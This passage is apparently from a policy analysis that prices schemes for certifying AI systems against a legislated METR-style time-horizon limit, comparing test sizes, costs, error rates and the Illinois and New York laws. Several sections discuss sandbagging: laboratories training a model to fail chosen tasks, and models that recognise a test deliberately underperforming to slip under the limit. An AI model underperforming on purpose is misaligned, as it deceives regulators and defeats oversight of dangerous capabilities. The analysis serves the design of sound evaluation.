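An 80% limit of 3.2 hours would not restrict the same systems as a 50% limit of 16 hours. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's standard curve gives 12 hours at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 10. Opus 4.6 would be below the 16-hour limit by a factor of 1.3 and below the 3.2-hour limit by a factor of 2.7, so a laboratory with a capable but unreliable model would much prefer the 80% limit.

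Whether a limit set at 50% or 80% success is better depends on what legislators fear. A system that succeeds half the time is already dangerous if an attacker can try the same thing many times, even if it fails some easier tasks. If legislators worry more about AI systems doing long jobs without supervision, reliability matters more and the 80% limit is more suitable.

METR's published 80% horizons are a poor guide to where the line would fall, because they come from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizons. According to METR, a model that improves on tasks it passes only 20% of the time can therefore have a shorter 80% horizon, and the 80% figure was "kind of an afterthought/robustness check". Noise in the human task times also makes the 80% horizons too short, according to METR's March analysis, and raising them by 20% may be justified.

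*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues for a far larger error in the other direction. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. The analysis allows for this and finds METR's 80% horizons about ten times too long. A statistician who works with METR agreed with the approach but got 80% horizons for recent models about twice as long as METR's, so the two analyses differ by a factor of around 20.

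An examiner who counts passes on a random sample of 3.2-hour tasks doesn't need to settle this dispute. The sample contains hard and easy tasks in their natural proportions, so the pass rate already reflects the variation in difficulty.

### Broken tasks

METR says on its results page that it doesn't publish horizons at a 99% success rate because they would need many more tasks, which would have to be very short, and would be much more sensitive to broken tasks. Kwa and colleagues likewise could not measure horizons at 95% with confidence. METR does publish 80% horizons, but the same problem affects them to a lesser degree.

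Suppose 5% of the tasks in the bank are impossible to pass, perhaps because the scoring program has a bug. This is plausible, since METR had to remove or revise many of its original tasks. Every system then loses one success in 20.

| Success rate in the law | Pass rate of a system at the limit | How much too short its horizon appears |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 11% |
| 80% | 76% | 24% |
| 99% | 94% | 88% |

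For a system exactly at the limit, the broken tasks raise the chance of a false clearance from 5% to about 11% in the 71-task test and to about 23% in the 90-task test at 80% success. They also make it more effective for a laboratory to train its model to fail on purpose. A system at the limit that deliberately fails one in ten of the tasks it would otherwise complete has about a 20% chance of clearance in the first test and 56% in the second.

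The best protection against broken tasks is to use only tasks that at least one person has passed under the same scoring program. At 3.2 hours per task, the examiner can afford to check the whole bank this way. This check won't catch faults that affect only AI systems, such as a missing tool, so staff should also read the transcripts of failed runs before counting them. There are fewer failed runs to read when the limit is set at an 80% success rate.

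## Six certification schemes priced for a 16-hour limit

A 71-task test can determine whether one system is above or below the limit, but a law would have to cover every new system, every year. The cost depends on who builds the tasks, how many developers share them, and how the law treats systems too close to the limit to classify. Two American states have already addressed some of these questions for a different kind of oversight.

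### The Illinois and New York laws

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers of frontier models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. From 2028, such developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial stake in the other. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own published safety framework, and the act doesn't require anyone to measure what the model can do.

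The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* puts its main duties on developers above the same revenue threshold but does not require audits. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), New York passed an audit requirement, then dropped it after months of negotiation that the industry heavily influenced. A California Legislature analysis describes a version of that state's law with yearly audits from 2030. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits.

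Illinois and New York each charge large developers a pro rata share of the cost of administering the state's law. A state could fund time-horizon tests with a similar levy.

### Twenty systems a year

Suppose five frontier laboratories each submit three systems a year for a ruling on a 16-hour limit, and five small developers each submit one, for a total of 20. METR added roughly 20 models to its results in the year to May 2026, and it says limited capacity makes it skip some releases.

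Twelve of the systems have time horizons of 4 hours and four have horizons of 64 hours. The other four are within a factor of two of the limit, at 10, 12, 14 and 24 hours, and only the 14-hour system is within 25%. Three of these are below the limit because laboratories have a reason to aim below it.

As before, it costs $19,200 to write a 16-hour task and time three successful human attempts at it, $500 for a run, and $36,000 for the two weeks that three staff spend on each test. The slope is 0.86. The examiner retires a task after ten uses in case it has leaked. Each scheme has the smallest task bank its test requires, and the cost of the first bank is spread over five years. All the totals are original calculations.

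In the first three schemes, each developer hires its own examiner, as in Illinois, and each examiner builds its own bank, so there are ten banks.

### A full test of every system

To tell systems apart at a ratio of 1.25, the examiner runs each system once on 670 tasks and clears it if it passes 313 or fewer. One bank costs 670 × $19,200, or $12.9 million, and ten cost $129 million. The yearly bill is

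- $25.7 million for a fifth of the ten banks;
- $25.7 million to replace tasks (20 × 670 uses, divided by ten uses per task, times $19,200);
- $6.7 million for 13,400 runs;
- $0.7 million for staff.

This comes to $58.9 million, or $2.9 million per system. It also takes 257,000 hours of human attempts a year, which is full-time work for about 130 engineers and about 100 times the total hours for METR's 2025 paper.

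The test almost never clears the 24-hour system or the 64-hour ones. It restricts the 12-hour system 6% of the time and the 14-hour system 57% of the time, which adds up to about 0.6 false restrictions a year.

The human times may be too rough for this precision to mean anything, because a shared error like the one ErnestScribbler considered would be much larger than the factor of 1.25 that the test resolves. The best argument for the extra tasks is that a statute can make the official task lengths binding, and the extra tasks then ensure that two equally capable systems get the same ruling, even if "16 hours" is not quite 16 hours. That consistency is worth something to competing laboratories, but probably not $59 million a year.

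Resolving a ratio of 2 takes only 71 tasks per system. Ten banks cost $13.6 million, or $2.7 million a year. Replacing tasks costs another $2.7 million a year, the 1,420 runs cost $0.7 million and the staff cost $0.7 million, for an annual total of $6.9 million. Using fewer tasks saves money but is worse for laboratories, because the test clears the 10-hour system 51% of the time, the 12-hour system 26% and the 14-hour system 12%. About two of these three lawful systems are therefore restricted every year.

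When banks are this small, some will also happen to be harder than others, even if all ten examiners are honest. With 71 tasks in each, the hardest of ten banks would typically make a system's horizon look shorter than it is by a factor of 1.4. A laboratory that found that examiner would in effect face a limit of nearly 23 hours instead of 16. Illinois forbids paying for a result, but it lets the developer choose the auditor. A horizon law could assign examiners at random or use a single bank.

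### A cheap screen first

Most of the 20 systems are so far from the limit that they don't need all 670 tasks. The examiner could start with 40 tasks, clear a system that passes 12 or fewer, restrict one that passes 28 or more, and continue to the full 670 only for the rest.

This screen settles 88% of the systems at 4 and 64 hours. On average it sends 5.6 systems a year to the full test: nearly always the four close ones, plus about two that were unlucky. The number of runs falls from 13,400 to

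20 × 40 + 5.6 × 630 ≈ 4,300

The runs then cost $2.2 million, replacing tasks costs $8.3 million and staff cost $0.9 million, for a total of $11.4 million instead of $33.1 million. The accuracy hardly changes. The probability of clearing a system exactly at the limit rises slightly, to just under 6%, because the system gets two chances to pass.

However, every examiner still needs a bank of 670 tasks, because no developer knows before the screen whether its next system will need the full test. The total is therefore $37.1 million a year. A developer could wait for the screen's result before paying for the other 630 tasks, but if a bank takes nine months to build, the system would be out of date before the ruling.

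### One secret bank, paid for by a levy

If all ten developers share one bank and the examiner screens first, the bank costs $12.9 million instead of $129 million, and the total falls to $14.0 million a year. Sharing would also cut the cost of the 71-task test from $6.9 million to $4.4 million.

Sharing doesn't reduce the cost of replacing tasks, because that cost depends on how often examiners use tasks, not on how many banks there are. The replacement cost is also the least certain figure in the budget, since nobody knows how many times a task can be used before it needs replacing.

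| Uses before a task must be replaced | Yearly cost of replacement, shared bank with a screen |
|---|---|
| 1 | $83 million |
| 10 | $8.3 million |
| 100 | $0.8 million |

A closed model runs on its developer's computers, so the text of every task passes through them. For tests of open-weight models, METR will use only hosting companies that promise to keep no data from its private tasks. An examiner would need the same promise from every laboratory, and a way to check that it is kept. The Illinois act protects the developer's own secrets by letting it forbid its auditor to copy documents or even take notes.

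Sharing one bank also means that a single laboratory could make it unusable. A full test shows the laboratory all 670 tasks, and if it keeps them, the examiner has none left for testing any system. Doubling the bank would add $2.6 million a year and limit each full test to half of it. I expect the screen to provide most of the protection, though, because about 14 of the 20 systems are never given more than 40 tasks.

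Replacing tasks can also shift the limit itself, as METR's estimates shifted when it changed its task suite. If each task is used ten times, the examiner replaces about 430 of the 670 tasks every year, and human completion times for each new batch must be measured as carefully as for the first. People will probably have to write the new tasks too, since AI systems did badly when METR had them design evaluations.

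If five frontier laboratories split the bill equally, each would owe $2.8 million a year. The Illinois act lets the state recover deficits from earlier years, so an agency could build the task bank first and collect the money later.

### A test named in the law

A legislature could instead name 71 tasks and define the limit by them. The tasks cost $1.4 million once and are never replaced. Because the test no longer has to represent a wider class of tasks, three runs of each task are enough to resolve a ratio of 1.25 on those 71 tasks. The examiner makes 4,260 runs a year for $2.1 million, and the total with staff is $3.1 million.

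The test wrongly restricts about 0.9 systems a year when the estimate accounts for luck in which tasks the legislature picked. A system whose horizon across all such tasks is exactly 16 hours has a 27% chance of being cleared. The same luck in task selection affects every later ruling.

Deliberate failure is a much bigger danger. A 64-hour system passes about 54 of the 71 tasks and needs to get down to 33. Its developer only has to train it to fail 21 particular tasks, which would leave its other abilities intact. Even without that training, the system might fail on purpose if it recognised the test and had a reason to. A November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* describes recent models as increasingly able to tell tests of alignment from tests of capability, often because an environment looks fake.

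The examiner could catch the crudest cases with a second, secret set of 71 tasks. If a 64-hour system scored 47% on the named tasks and 77% on the secret ones, the gap would be hard to explain except as deliberate underperformance. But a 24-hour system needs to lose only 12 percentage points to appear below the limit, and a comparison with a 5% false alarm rate would detect that less than half the time. An examiner with 71 secret tasks could also use those as the test instead.

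### A fixed budget and a default ruling

The last scheme spends $20,000 on runs for each system, enough for the 40-task screen, and does no further testing. The law assigns every unresolved system to the same side of the limit. With a shared 40-task bank, this scheme costs $2.8 million a year: $1.5 million to replace tasks, $0.7 million for staff, $0.4 million for runs and $0.2 million for the bank.

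If unresolved systems are restricted, the examiner wrongly restricts 4.2 systems a year, nearly always the ones at 10, 12 and 14 hours plus one or two of the 4-hour systems. If unresolved systems are cleared, the examiner wrongly restricts almost none but clears 1.4 systems a year that are over the limit. The 24-hour system is usually cleared, and a 64-hour system is cleared about every other year. A system exactly at the limit is cleared 99% of the time.

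Clearing unresolved systems by default also rewards developers for making a system expensive to test. At $1,500 a run, $20,000 buys only 13 tasks, which would leave most of the 4-hour and 64-hour systems unresolved too. The law can prevent this by setting the budget in tasks rather than dollars.

Restricting by default is easier to defend, because the developer can be allowed to pay for more testing. A second draw of 40 tasks leaves about one 4-hour system in 70 unresolved and raises the chance of clearing a system at the limit from 0.8% to 1.6%. Alternatively, the examiner could rule by the majority of the 40 results. In this scenario, that produces about 0.8 false restrictions and 0.1 false clearances a year, but it clears a system at the limit 44% of the time.

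### Trying again until the system passes

Every one of these schemes breaks down if a laboratory can repeat the test freely. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of clearing a system at the limit, the chance of at least one clearance in k attempts is

1 − 0.95^k

The table applies this to the 71-task test, with fresh tasks each time.

| Attempts | System at the 16-hour limit | 18-hour system | 12-hour system |
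|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% | 26% |
| 2 | 10% | 4% | 46% |
| 3 | 14% | 5% | 60% |
| 5 | 23% | 9% | 79% |
| 10 | 40% | 17% | 95% |

An attempt costs about $208,000, including wear on the tasks. A laboratory with a system at the limit would need 20 attempts on average to pass, which would cost $4.2 million. That may be little to pay for the right to sell the system.

The true odds could be worse, because *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Jerry Kaplan, 2026) cites Messing's finding that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the examiner's standard errors were 40% too small, the 5% chance would really be 16%, and at least one of five attempts would succeed 59% of the time.

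If retests were banned, the 12-hour system would unfairly be denied clearance three times in four, even though it is under the limit. The law could instead allow a fixed number of attempts and divide the permitted 5% error rate among them. Allowing two attempts at 2.5% each raises the number of tasks per attempt from 70 to about 89, and allowing five at 1% each raises it to 113.

The law then has to say when a changed system counts as a new one. Otherwise a laboratory could make a trivial update and start again with a full set of attempts. A cleared system could also drift over the limit, because providers update models without changing their names, as Kaplan points out. The Illinois and New York laws require new disclosures for a "substantially modified" model, but they leave each large developer to describe how it decides what qualifies. That would give developers too much discretion here,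 because they want their systems to come in under the limit.

### Who could pay

There appears to be no published estimate of what an Illinois audit will cost. The nearest figure is for a different bill, on automated decisions. *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) used four language models to estimate that bill's cost at $2 million to $6 million per firm over a decade, or $200,000 to $600,000 a year. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S* calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable" and reports that language models predicted much higher costs than the official figures.

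For a frontier laboratory with three systems a year, the full test at a ratio of 1.25 costs $7.5 million a year. That is 1.5% of revenue for a company at the $500 million line, and much less for the largest ones. The 71-task test costs such a laboratory $0.9 million a year. Laboratories could afford any of the six schemes but might choose not to pay. Illinois fines a developer that skips its audit at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. With similar penalties, skipping the most expensive test would be cheaper than taking it. New York's fines were originally ten times as high, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A levy is harder to avoid, because Illinois can collect the unpaid amount on top of a penalty.

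A small developer with one system and $20 million in revenue would pay $4.2 million a year for the most precise test, about a fifth of its revenue. Even the 71-task test would cost it $480,000. Exempting small developers, as both states mostly do, would spare them this cost, but a small company could then build a system above the 16-hour limit by improving someone else's open-weight model. It makes more sense to test everyone's systems and charge only the large developers.

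A public agency could run the named test, the fixed budget or a shared 71-task test for $3 million to $4.4 million a year, less than the $5 million that METR said each of its main programmes could use in 2026. Recruiting enough people would be harder than raising the money, because the shared bank with a screen needs about 54,000 hours of human attempts a year, equivalent to 27 engineers working full time without AI.

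| Scheme | Tasks to build at the start | Runs per year | Human attempts per year | Weeks per ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test, ratio 1.25 | 6,700 | 13,400 | 257,000 hours | 2 |
| Full test, ratio 2 | 710 | 1,420 | 27,000 hours | 2 |
| Screen, then full test | 6,700 | 4,300 | 170,000 hours | 2, or 4 if close |
| Shared bank with a screen | 670 | 4,300 | 54,000 hours | 2, or 4 if close |
| Test named in the law | 71 | 4,260 | 1,400 hours | 2 |
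| Fixed budget | 40 | 800 | 8,400 hours | 2 |

The prices depend heavily on the cost of a run. If a run cost $10,000 instead of $500, the named test would cost about $44 million a year and the separate 71-task tests about $20 million. The named test would cost more at that price because it relies on repeat runs. If the slope were 0.6 instead of 0.86, the tests would need about twice as many tasks for the same accuracy.

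| Scheme | Cost per year | False restrictions per year | False clearances per year | Chance of clearing a system exactly at the limit | Who could bear it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test, ratio 1.25 | $58.9 million | 0.6 | almost none | 5% | Frontier laboratories, if enough engineers exist |
| Full test, ratio 2 | $6.9 million | 2.1 | almost none | 5% | Frontier laboratories; a strain for small developers |
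| Screen, then full test | $37.1 million | 0.6 | almost none | just under 6% | Frontier laboratories |
| Shared bank with a screen | $14.0 million | 0.6 | almost none | just under 6% | A public agency, with a levy on large developers |
| Test named in the law | $3.1 million | 0.9, if nobody cheats | 0.01, if nobody cheats | 27% | A public agency or any developer |
| Fixed budget, unresolved systems restricted | $2.8 million | 4.2 | almost none | 0.8% | A public agency; the errors fall on developers |
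| Fixed budget, unresolved systems cleared | $2.8 million | almost none | 1.4 | 99% | A public agency; the errors fall on the public |
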